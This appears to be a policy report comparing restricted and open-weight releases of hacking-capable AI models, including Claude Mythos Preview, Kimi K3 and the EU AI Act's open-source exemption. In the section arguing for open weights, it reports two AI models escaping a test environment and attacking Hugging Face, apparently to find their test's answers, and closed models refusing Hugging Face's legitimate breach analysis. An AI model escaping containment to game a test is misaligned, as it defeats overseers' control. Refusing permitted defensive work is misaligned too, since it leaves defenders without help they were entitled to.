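The second difficulty is the filter, which counts as part of the data preparation code. A program that finds hazardous documents to delete them can just as easily collect them, including from other people's text. If well-chosen data is what attackers lack, as O'Brien and colleagues suspect, a published filter would do much of the selection for them. The framework's option of linking to the raw dataset and publishing the preparation code would be the worst choice here, because it would give an attacker both the original documents and the tool for finding the dangerous ones.

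O'Brien and colleagues faced this problem on a small scale. They released their models and filtering code but withheld their "dataset of filtered pretraining data", apparently meaning the documents the filter had removed. Since the original collection was public, someone could probably recreate much of it, so withholding it would at most slow an attacker down. Little was at stake, because they used a harmless stand-in and weak models. A company filtering for real weapons knowledge would have better reason to keep the detection program and the list of terms private as well.

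That company's caution would make its release less complete. If it published the filtered corpus but not the complete preparation code, a strict reading would drop its model from Class I to Class II, while a point score might take away only a point or two. Glarou and Jaggi's new method creates a sharper conflict, because a developer who trains a model to get worse at a subject presumably has to use text about that subject. The hazardous text would then be part of the training data, and a developer that left it out of the release could not claim to have published all its data.

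A developer can still disclose a lot about a filter without helping an attacker, such as what share of the documents the filter removed, which broad subjects they came from, how often it made mistakes on a harmless test set, and how much computing it used. Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often leave out even the amount of data removed, which makes it hard to learn why one filter works and another doesn't. OpenAI adds to this problem by withholding all the training data for gpt-oss, which also keeps the model's openness score low.

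Outsiders with access to the filtered corpus could search it for dangerous documents the filter had missed, but they could not see what it had removed by mistake. A crude blocklist might discard most writing about vaccines, or filter one language much more heavily than another. A vaccine researcher would notice only that the model knew oddly little about the subject.

They also could not confirm that the developer had trained the model on the filtered corpus rather than the original. Fine-tuning offers a rough check. If a model recovers a supposedly missing ability after a few dozen steps, it probably learned the subject in pre-training. If it needs thousands, the developer's account is more believable. Quick recovery doesn't always mean that the developer used the unfiltered corpus, because a model can pick up a dangerous ability from documents that look innocent, and researchers can't yet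 predict when this will happen.

Casper and colleagues suggest that developers could use cryptographic proofs of training to show that they had excluded a certain kind of data, if such proofs ever become practical for large models. But a proof would show only that the developer had excluded whatever its filter flagged, so someone would still have to evaluate the filter.

Restricted release is the most practical way to let somebody check a developer's data filter. The experts who assembled the papers used in the *Deep Ignorance* attacks share them only with researchers who register, and a developer could show its filter and rejected documents to vetted auditors on similar terms. The auditors could then measure how much harmless biology text the filter removed and how much hazardous text it missed. The developer would get no credit for this in the Model Openness Framework.

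## Claude Mythos Preview and Kimi K3 as opposite release decisions

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because it judged the model too good at breaking into software. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and within two weeks anyone could download the weights. K3 was less capable at hacking, so the two companies faced somewhat different choices. But K3 could sometimes complete a simulated attack on a company network by itself. Open-weight models have kept improving since.

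### Anthropic's restricted release

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), first published on 7 April, reports that AI models can now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It says Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers over a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.

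Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

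Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling to the public, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system.

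Anthropic did not plan to withhold such abilities from the public permanently. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. In October Anthropic opened three tiers of access for security professionals, who can apply for models that block fewer requests.

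### Moonshot's open weights

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. According to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, the company's technical report placed K3 a little behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance. In its model card, *Kimi K3*, Moonshot says it released the full weights to make "frontier intelligence openly available".

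The release also made business sense because other companies could serve customers Moonshot had to turn away. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that by 27 July seven providers were selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own price of $3 and $15 per million tokens. That is less than an eighth of the price of Mythos Preview.

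The Kimi K3 License limits this competition. Willison quotes a clause that requires certain companies selling hosted services to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially, if their revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. Moonshot's materials accordingly call K3 "open weight", which is more accurate than the "open source" in Yicai's headline.

Four days before the promised release date for K3's weights, AISI and its counterpart in the US government, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a test of the model's hacking ability. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking.

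The testers also asked K3 to attack 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web page code. The best models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, but K3 never did. It got partway often enough to score 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 7 April 2026 | 16 July 2026 |
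| Who could use it | Selected organisations | Anyone, with weights available by 27 July |
| Terms | Access through Anthropic and its cloud partners | Own licence, with a condition for some large hosting companies |
| Price per million tokens, in and out | $25 and $125 | $3 and $15 |
| "The Last Ones" completed | 6 of 10 attempts | 1 of 10 attempts |
| Can the developer withdraw it? | Yes | Only from its own service |

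### What the openness schemes would make of them

The Model Openness Framework gives neither model a class, although their developers made opposite decisions about releasing a hazardous capability. Mythos Preview does not qualify because Anthropic withheld the weights, and K3 does not qualify because its licence restricts commercial use.

Under the rules of Artificial Analysis, K3 earns three points for its downloadable weights, while Mythos Preview, which had no public API, earns none. But the points don't depend on how well a model can hack. If Anthropic had put the weights of Mythos Preview online under the Apache 2.0 licence and disclosed nothing else, the model would have scored 33 out of 100. A small translation model released on the same terms would get the same score.

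Moonshot released K3's weights but did not disclose more about its work than Anthropic did. Nvidia's page for K3 lists the size of the training data, the way Moonshot collected it and the details of its testing as undisclosed. Anthropic published hundreds of pages about Claude Mythos Preview, which few people could use. Someone who knew only each model's openness tier could not have worked out which one its developer should withhold.

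### How large the Mythos advance was

Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and reaches different conclusions about finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are working methods of using a flaw to take over a machine or steal data. An attacker needs both skills.

Mythos Preview was a real advance in exploit capability. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend.

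Epoch AI gives two reasons why some observers had called Claude Mythos Preview and Kimi K3 equal. Several comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Several tests were also too easy for both models to show a difference between them.

The evidence on discovering flaws is harder to interpret. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given out up to $100 million in credits for this work, so the organisations were also searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

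The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used other AI tools on their code before Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. But Epoch AI says the model generally raises fewer false alarms than its predecessors and is better at judging which flaws matter, which saves people a lot of time.

So the restriction withheld less help with finding flaws than it first seemed to, because other models were already good at that, but it withheld a great deal of help with writing exploits. Exploits are also more dangerous to release. Software companies can use a list of flaws to fix their products, while a criminal with the same list still has to turn one of them into an attack.

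### The case for holding a model back

A company can loosen restrictions on a model later, but it can't recall weights it has published. Anthropic could correct an overly cautious decision in June by launching Fable 5. If Moonshot had discovered in August that K3 was far more dangerous than the tests suggested, it could have done very little.

Restriction also gives defenders a head start, which AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes as preparation time. If Apple can search its own software with the best available model for several months before criminals have a similar one, it can fix many flaws that they would otherwise have found first.

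Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's partners used the time. A social media post reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarises a study of 13 large American firms with access to Mythos Preview. These firms disclosed about 120% more flaws, or roughly 36 extra per firm each month, compared with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not get the model. The gain was only about 40% compared with 26 large firms outside China.

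Even the smaller figure may overstate the model's effect, because Anthropic chose the firms and probably picked ones that were ready to do the work. The count also leaves out flaws that companies fixed without telling anyone. Still, a 40% gain in a few months would be useful even if only half of it came from the restricted release.

Monitoring is a limited advantage because the provider has to recognise an attack, and writing an exploit to test one's own server looks much like writing one to break into someone else's. Providers can reduce this problem by checking who the customer is, as Anthropic does with its tiers, but the checks work only while the provider controls access to the model.

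### The case for giving everyone the weights

The Glasswing partners included some of the richest companies in the world and only one bank. Attackers also target organisations outside the partnership, and thousands of hospitals, town councils and small software firms have systems to defend. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports Moonshot's argument that open-weight models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old, neglected systems.

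The best example for this argument came in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped from the company's closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, apparently to find the answers to their test. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) identifies one as GPT-5.6 Sol and the other as a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion.

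Hugging Face's staff first asked leading closed models to help analyse the attack. The models' safeguards blocked the work because it involved malware, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, where no provider could refuse the request.

This is strong evidence that crude refusals hurt defenders. It also counts against the idea that closed models are safe by default, since closed models carried out the attack. It is weaker evidence on whether a company should release the weights of a model like Mythos Preview, because GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job despite being much less capable at hacking. Hugging Face might also have managed with a closed model if the provider had verified Hugging Face in advance, but a company in the middle of an attack may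 not have time to apply and may not want to send its private logs to an outside supplier.

The same willingness helps attackers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Papadatos seems right about hospitals, since a model that can find flaws does not give them the staff to install the repairs.

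Defenders also benefit from not depending on a supplier. In June 2026, the US government restricted foreign use of Anthropic's most advanced models. The Independent's *Cyber security experts warn White House of ‘dangerous’ Anthropic ban* (2026) reports that researchers and leaders from companies including Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom protested that the order was harming efforts to protect the internet. Such an order would not cut off a foreign security team that had its own copy of K3.

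Few teams can run K3 themselves, though. Its files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and a configuration that Mozilla examined calls for 64 or more AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most users will rent it from a hosting company. They still benefit from competition, because any user, including a criminal, can move to another host if one raises its prices or refuses their requests.

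Releasing weights also benefits research. AISI, which takes the dangers seriously, notes that some of its safety research requires access to weights. Moonshot's release let universities study the internals of a model close to the best in the world. They could not do this with Mythos Preview, because even a long model card does not give researchers access to the weights.

### Marginal risk in 2024 and now

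The idea of marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond the harm people can already do, comes from a period when open-weight models were further behind closed ones. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way to assess it. An assessor first names a specific threat, then works out how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences cope. The assessor then looks for evidence of what open models add, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that most research at the time skipped some of these steps, so nobody could say how much risk open models added.

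NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, took a similar view in its July 2024 report. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting the open-weight models then available or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. That was sensible advice in 2024, because anyone seeking dangerous capabilities would have started with a closed model.

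A criminal group that has broken into a poorly defended company's network might use K3 to take over the rest of it. Before July, the group could have downloaded GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 of the simulated attack. K3 reached step 17 and occasionally finished the attack. The simulation had no defenders watching for intruders, so a well-protected company would be harder to attack. On these figures, K3 added a moderate risk, mostly to organisations that were already easy targets.

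K3 may have given criminals more than its distance behind the closed American models implies. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards before testing them, to measure the most the models could do. Criminals who use the public versions have to get past those safeguards, but they can use all of K3's ability.

Marginal risk has to be measured against the models attackers can already use, which excludes a restricted model like Mythos Preview. A company might defend releasing the weights of a Mythos-class model on the grounds that Mythos Preview already exists, but the release would still give attackers a class of model they couldn't use before.

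Moonshot's later policy leaves room for this mistake. When the company introduced its next model, K3.1 Pro, it said it aimed not to release weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It had removed hacking material from the model's training data and exercises. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, against 90.5% for a version trained without these precautions. The precautions were welcome, since Moonshot's previous model had no effective safeguards against use for hacking, but K3.1 Pro still beat that model on the test. And if "the absolute frontier" includes closed models that only vetted customers can use, the policy would let Moonshot release a model much more dangerous than anything the public already has.

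As open-weight models approach the best closed ones, each release may add little to the one before, although the additions accumulate. But the first open-weight release to match the restricted models would add a lot at once. After that, a second developer would protect very little by withholding an equally capable model.

### How much time a restriction buys

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on 3 December, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. Each model's lag is the time from the release of the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score on an index of general ability to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. K3 was 95 days behind, and K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, was 64 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind.

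A model's general ability is an imperfect guide to its hacking ability, especially when the developer has filtered the training data. AISI and Epoch AI have measured hacking separately, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises its October analysis. The type of test also matters. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a longer lag for open models on tests with private questions, perhaps because developers can prepare their models for public ones.

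| Source | What it measured | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Raschka | General ability, K3 | 95 days |
| Raschka | General ability, Amazon Ergo | 175 days |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
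| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

AISI's figure had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so on its tests the delay has shrunk.

Raschka's method doesn't count models like Mythos Preview, which the public could not use. Defenders with access to such a model get a head start that includes both the restricted period and the delay before similar open weights are released. Fable 5 came out 63 days after the Glasswing announcement, and K3.1 Pro, which scored above Fable 5, followed 148 days after that. The first partners therefore had access to a Mythos-class model 211 days, or about seven months, before the release of open weights at a similar general level. Only the first two months came from limiting the model to selected organisations, while the other five came from Anthropic keeping its weights private, as it always does, as its competitors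 caught up.

Seven months is not long for repairing software. Suppose a manufacturer finds a flaw in a hospital's records system on day 20 and repairs it on day 60, and the hospital installs the update on day 150. If attackers get a comparable open-weight model after 211 days, the hospital has two months to spare. If they get it after 95 days, the hospital is exposed for 55 days. If they get it after 64 days, just after the manufacturer publishes its repair, the hospital is exposed for nearly three months.

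Even this is too optimistic, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that were already public but had not yet reached users. For six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 turned fixes into working attacks that cost about $1,000 each and needed a single click from the victim. Attackers who can do this don't need to match Mythos Preview at finding flaws, because they can wait for defenders to find them.

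By November the gap was already small for simpler attacks. The testing company Vals had models attack two simulated networks. A version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol restricted to approved customers met about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%, according to Mediafax. On the harder network, where the models had to break into one company to reach another, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. Each DeepSeek attempt cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for the OpenAI model.

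The delay could grow again if closed models make another jump like the one in April. Laboratories also have better private models than the ones Raschka can measure. But a developer that restricts a dangerous model today should probably plan for defenders to have a few months, and should use that time to get updates installed as well as to find flaws. Restriction seems well worth the trouble if those months are used this way, even though it can't keep a capability from spreading for long.

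### The American dispute

The US government was already uneasy about Chinese models before K3 appeared. The State Department had warned American companies about them on 8 July, and congressional committees had opened inquiries into firms that used them, according to The State of AI. K3 greatly increased that concern. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 21 July that the US could impose sanctions on foreign models found to be stealing from American companies.

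The alleged theft was distillation, training one model on the answers of another. AskFuzz reports that White House adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's technology, but added that lawful distillation was important to open innovation. If Kratsios is right, even a closed model can help its open-weight competitors catch up, and some of the delay Raschka measured would depend on how well companies detect such copying.

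On 24 July, amid reports that officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, 77 companies and other organisations published a letter defending open weights. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X, writing that open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). By early August the letter had 235 signatories, including OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

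Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* covers the dangers more openly than Huang's post. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of weights once they are released, and that altered versions are hard to trace, but they argue that defenders need capable models too. In the copy published by Microsoft, they ask for targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying instead of broad restrictions on distillation.

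The signatories have a good case against a general ban, which would remove thousands of harmless models along with the few that might be dangerous. Their argument is less convincing for a model that is much better at attacking than any the public already has. They also have money at stake, as Nvidia does when it sells chips to people who want to run their own models.

Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. According to PPC Land (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Anthropic would gain customers if American firms had to give up Chinese models, and it had written in April that the US and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. But neither fact shows that it asked for a ban, and restricting its own model is different from asking the government to outlaw other developers' models.

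The White House introduced a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of certain closed models. The Next Web reported that it did not cover open-weight models. If the purpose is to catch dangers before they become permanent, open-weight models should come first, because their weights can't be recalled once published. The British and American test of K3 showed that outside reviewers can produce useful results in the days between a model's announcement and the publication of its weights.

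In November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (described in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). The chairmen named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users, and warned that replacing the models later could take years. They recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative.

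These proposals address dependence on a foreign supplier and the possibility that its models contain hidden faults. They would do little about hacking, since criminals with a copy of K3 don't depend on federal contracts. Replacing Chinese open models with American ones wouldn't help with that either. If an American company released the weights of a model as good at writing exploits as Mythos Preview, foreign attackers could download it as easily as they downloaded K3.

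## The EU AI Act's open-source exemption and its risk threshold

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) exempts some developers who release their models openly from part of the paperwork it requires. The exemption doesn't apply to models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls a systemic risk, so the risk threshold takes priority over openness.

These rules apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into other companies' products. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech does not count, however large it is. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the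 Act means, but the Commission will follow them when it enforces the rules.

### Which duties the exemption lifts

| Duty | Ordinary model | Exempt open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU (developers based elsewhere) | Yes | No | Yes |
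| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | No | No | Yes |

The exemption, in Articles 53(2) and 54(6), removes the first three duties. Two of them cover information that the public would not have seen. The technical documentation goes to the Commission's AI Office on request and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, includes the training process, computing resources and energy use. The other documents go to companies that build products on the model, and describe where the training data came from and how the developer selected it.

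The copyright policy and the public summary remain because, as the European Commission accepts, an open-source release may reveal little about the training data.

### What a developer must publish to qualify

To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish the weights, information about the architecture, and information about how to use the model. The usage information must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its abilities and limitations, and what a programmer needs to build it into a product. The exemption requires less than Class III, the lowest class in the Model Openness Framework, which also includes evaluation results and a technical report. It also requires less than the Open Source AI Definition, which includes training code.

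The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model. According to the European Commission, a licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, bans redistribution, requires extra permission above a certain number of users, or requires users to buy a separate licence for particular commercial uses. Llama 2's licence would fail because of its limit of 700 million monthly users.

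The Commission is more tolerant of safety restrictions than the Model Openness Framework. It first writes that a licence may restrict use only through attribution and share-alike terms, but later allows proportionate bans on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights. The Commission might therefore accept BLOOM's licence, although it does not meet the Model Openness Framework's requirements. Developers may also verify users' identities before letting them download the weights, as long as this doesn't unfairly exclude people, for example because of their country of origin. A model would not qualify for the exemption if its developer gave the weights only to a few chosen organisations.

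Finally, the developer may not make money from access to the model. That rules out charging businesses while letting academics use it for free, offering it only on a website with paid advertising, or collecting users' personal data for anything beyond security. The developer may sell optional support or a premium version, provided the open model works without it.

### Where the exemption ends

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and could significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to public health or security, for example. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure these directly before a model exists, so Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This is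 a hundred times the rule-of-thumb level for a general-purpose model.

The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which usually means before training begins. This timing suits open-weight models because nobody can undo their release. The developer may argue that its model will not match the most advanced ones, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model from classification, which is especially sensible for open-weight models because users can retrain them not to refuse requests.

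The exemption is justified by the fact that publishing a model's weights and instructions may tell customers much of what they need to know. It ends at the risk threshold because publishing them does nothing to stop someone from using the model in a cyberattack.

Computing power is a rough guide to danger. An analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a comment that DeepSeek reached frontier capabilities with less computing power, and that the EU should adjust the threshold over time. A developer that trains its model on a stronger model's answers must generally count the operations used to generate private training text, but not those used to train the stronger model. Its model can therefore gain abilities that took more computing power to develop than the official count shows. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, but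 someone must first identify the model. A narrow model that designs proteins would probably escape these rules altogether, even if it could help design a pathogen.

The comparison with "the most advanced models" creates a different problem, because the Commission expects that level to rise. Suppose that in 2028 a company wants to release the weights of a model that writes exploits as well as Claude Mythos Preview did, and closed models are by then far more capable. The company could argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced. But if no earlier open-weight model had the same ability, the release would still carry a high marginal risk, which the Act's definition does not measure.

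The rules on modified models also do little about the removal of a model's refusals, where open weights are most vulnerable. Someone who modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, which the Commission usually judges by whether it took more than a third of the original training computation. Removing refusals takes far less, so someone who makes a model dangerous this way would normally have no duties under these rules, and the original developer is left to anticipate the change.

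### Three models under the rules

A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. The table applies this estimate to three hypothetical models.

| | Small fully open model | Model with a restrictive licence | Very large open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 8 billion | 400 billion |
| Training tokens | 5 trillion | 15 trillion | 15 trillion |
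| Estimated operations | 2.1 × 10^23 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Large services need separate permission | MIT |
| Training data and code | Published | Withheld | Withheld |
| Exempt? | Yes | No | No |
| Duties | Copyright policy and training summary | All the basic duties | All the basic duties, plus those for systemic risk |

The small model's developer has only two duties left, and it can write the training summary easily because it has already published the data. Training a 1-billion-parameter version of the same model would have taken about 3 × 10^22 operations, so that version would probably fall outside the rules altogether.

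The second developer could gain the exemption by switching to Apache 2.0 and publishing adequate instructions, without revealing anything more about how it trained the model.

The licence makes no difference for the third developer, which would have to test the model and reduce its risks even if it also published all its data and code. Some of its other duties would achieve less than for a closed model, because protecting the weights from theft is pointless once they are online, and people would keep their copies if the Commission ordered a recall.

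A fully open and fairly harmless model can also come close to the threshold. By the same estimate, the original training of the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, nearly two-thirds of the limit. A somewhat larger successor would lose the exemption, though a team that already publishes so much would find the extra documentation easier than most teams would.

It is harder to tell whether Kimi K3 exceeds the threshold. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. But outsiders can't calculate its training compute, because Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used and large models often use only some of their parameters for each token. K3 would probably not be exempt in any case, because its licence imposes a condition on some large hosting companies.

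### Amendments and enforcement in 2026

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) changed many parts of the Act but did not change the articles on the exemption and the 10^25 threshold. It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as safety components in regulated products, to December 2027 or August 2028. It took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley.

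The amendment also bans AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, if the system is meant for this or lacks reasonable safeguards against it. Releasing a system as open source does not excuse its developer, but it affects what the developer is expected to do when users get round the safeguards, since a company that runs a website can do more about this than one that has published a file. This is better than a general exemption for open-source systems because the ban depends on what a system does, and the release method matters only for what the developer can still control.

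On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had only 36 staff when these powers took effect, The Next Web reported, and the AI Office had struggled to get access to Anthropic's Mythos. Access isn't a problem with open weights, because the office's staff can download the model. But they still have to test it, and the developer of an exempt model doesn't have to keep any technical documentation ready.

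### Does the exemption reward openwashing?

An exemption gives companies a financial reason to call their models open source, and a company that can qualify by releasing its weights has less reason to publish anything else. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, who founded the European Open Source AI Index, made this objection in *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (2024), a year before the exemption took effect. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) cites their paper for the complaint that developers market models as open source while hiding essential design decisions.

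The Commission's guidelines answer part of the objection. A company can't qualify for the exemption by calling its model open source if the licence limits commercial use, as Llama 2's does. Developers of open models must still have a copyright policy and provide a training summary, which cover the subjects companies most prefer not to discuss.

But the objection still holds for a company that releases only its weights, under Apache 2.0, and a good set of instructions. The Act treats such a release as highly transparent, so it excuses the company from documenting how it trained and tested the model. This seems to be a mistake, because DeepSeek and Alibaba released their weights but scored low on the 2025 transparency index. A start-up that builds a medical product on an exempt model can read what the model does but may never learn how its developer chose the training data. The developer of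 a closed model would have to give the start-up that information.

The exemption also misses some of the most open developers. Below the risk threshold, a company that releases little more than its weights under a permissive licence could be exempt, but a research institute that publishes its weights, data and code and forbids commercial use of the weights could not. (The institute might still argue that it isn't supplying the model as part of a commercial activity, in which case none of these duties would apply.)

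The rule makes sense as help for businesses that want to use and adapt models freely, but not as a reward for transparency. Qiu and colleagues note that Singapore's framework for generative AI sets a more demanding standard, under which an open-source developer should provide all the code, documents and data needed to retrain the model.

### An economic model of the exemption

Qiu and colleagues used game theory to study when an exemption would lead a company to open its model. In their game, a generalist, such as Meta, has already built a general-purpose model, and a specialist, such as a medical software company, can fine-tune it for a particular market. Before they play, a regulator announces how open a model must be, on a scale from 0 to 1, to count as open source. It also sets a penalty for models that fall short, which includes the cost of complying with rules that open models are exempt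 from.

The generalist and the specialist first bargain over how to divide the revenue. The generalist then chooses how far to open its model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it. Opening the model makes fine-tuning cheaper but leaves the specialist to pay more of the running costs. The generalist saves on running costs but pays for documentation and a safe release. It also gives up revenue in return for a better reputation.

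If openness is w, the generalist's share of the revenue from a closed model is d, and the running cost per unit of performance is c, the specialist improves the model by

w × [1 − d(1 − w) − cw] / 2.

When d = 0.5 and c = 0.01, the specialist adds about 0.03 to the model's performance at an openness of 0.1 and about 0.19 at an openness of 0.5. The specialist invests more at the higher openness because its work costs less and it keeps more of the revenue.

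The main result is that the effect of regulation depends on how good the generalist's model was to begin with. When the model is weak, a suitable penalty can push the generalist to open it and leave both companies better off, because the specialist's improvements create enough extra revenue to share. When the model is strong, opening it helps the specialist at the generalist's expense. If the penalty is too small for the openness required, the generalist pays it and keeps the model closed. In extreme cases, the generalist withdraws the model from the market.

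A rough calculation shows how large the penalty must be. Suppose the model's performance and total revenue both stay at about 1, the generalist's share is 0.5, its reputational reward is 0.15 and the running cost is 0.01. Moving from closed to fully open would cost the generalist 0.5 in lost revenue and 1 for the release, but it would gain 0.15 in reputation and save 0.01 in running costs, for a net cost of 1.34. Opening halfway would cost half as much, so the penalty would have to exceed 0.67, or about two-thirds of total revenue. If the paperwork that the EU lifts is worth 1% of revenue, the saving would cover less than 1% of the move to full openness.

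These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that the exemption mostly benefits developers who would have released their weights anyway. If so, it does little to encourage developers to release weights as a form of openwashing, though it still lets those who would have released them anyway disclose less.

The result depends on assuming that revenue rises in proportion to performance, that the specialist's costs rise with the square of its improvement, and that an open developer's only reward is its reputation. Real companies also release weights to win customers for other products or to weaken a competitor. The model has one generalist and one specialist, and it reduces openness to a single number, so publishing a dataset and publishing weights can count as the same increase in openness.

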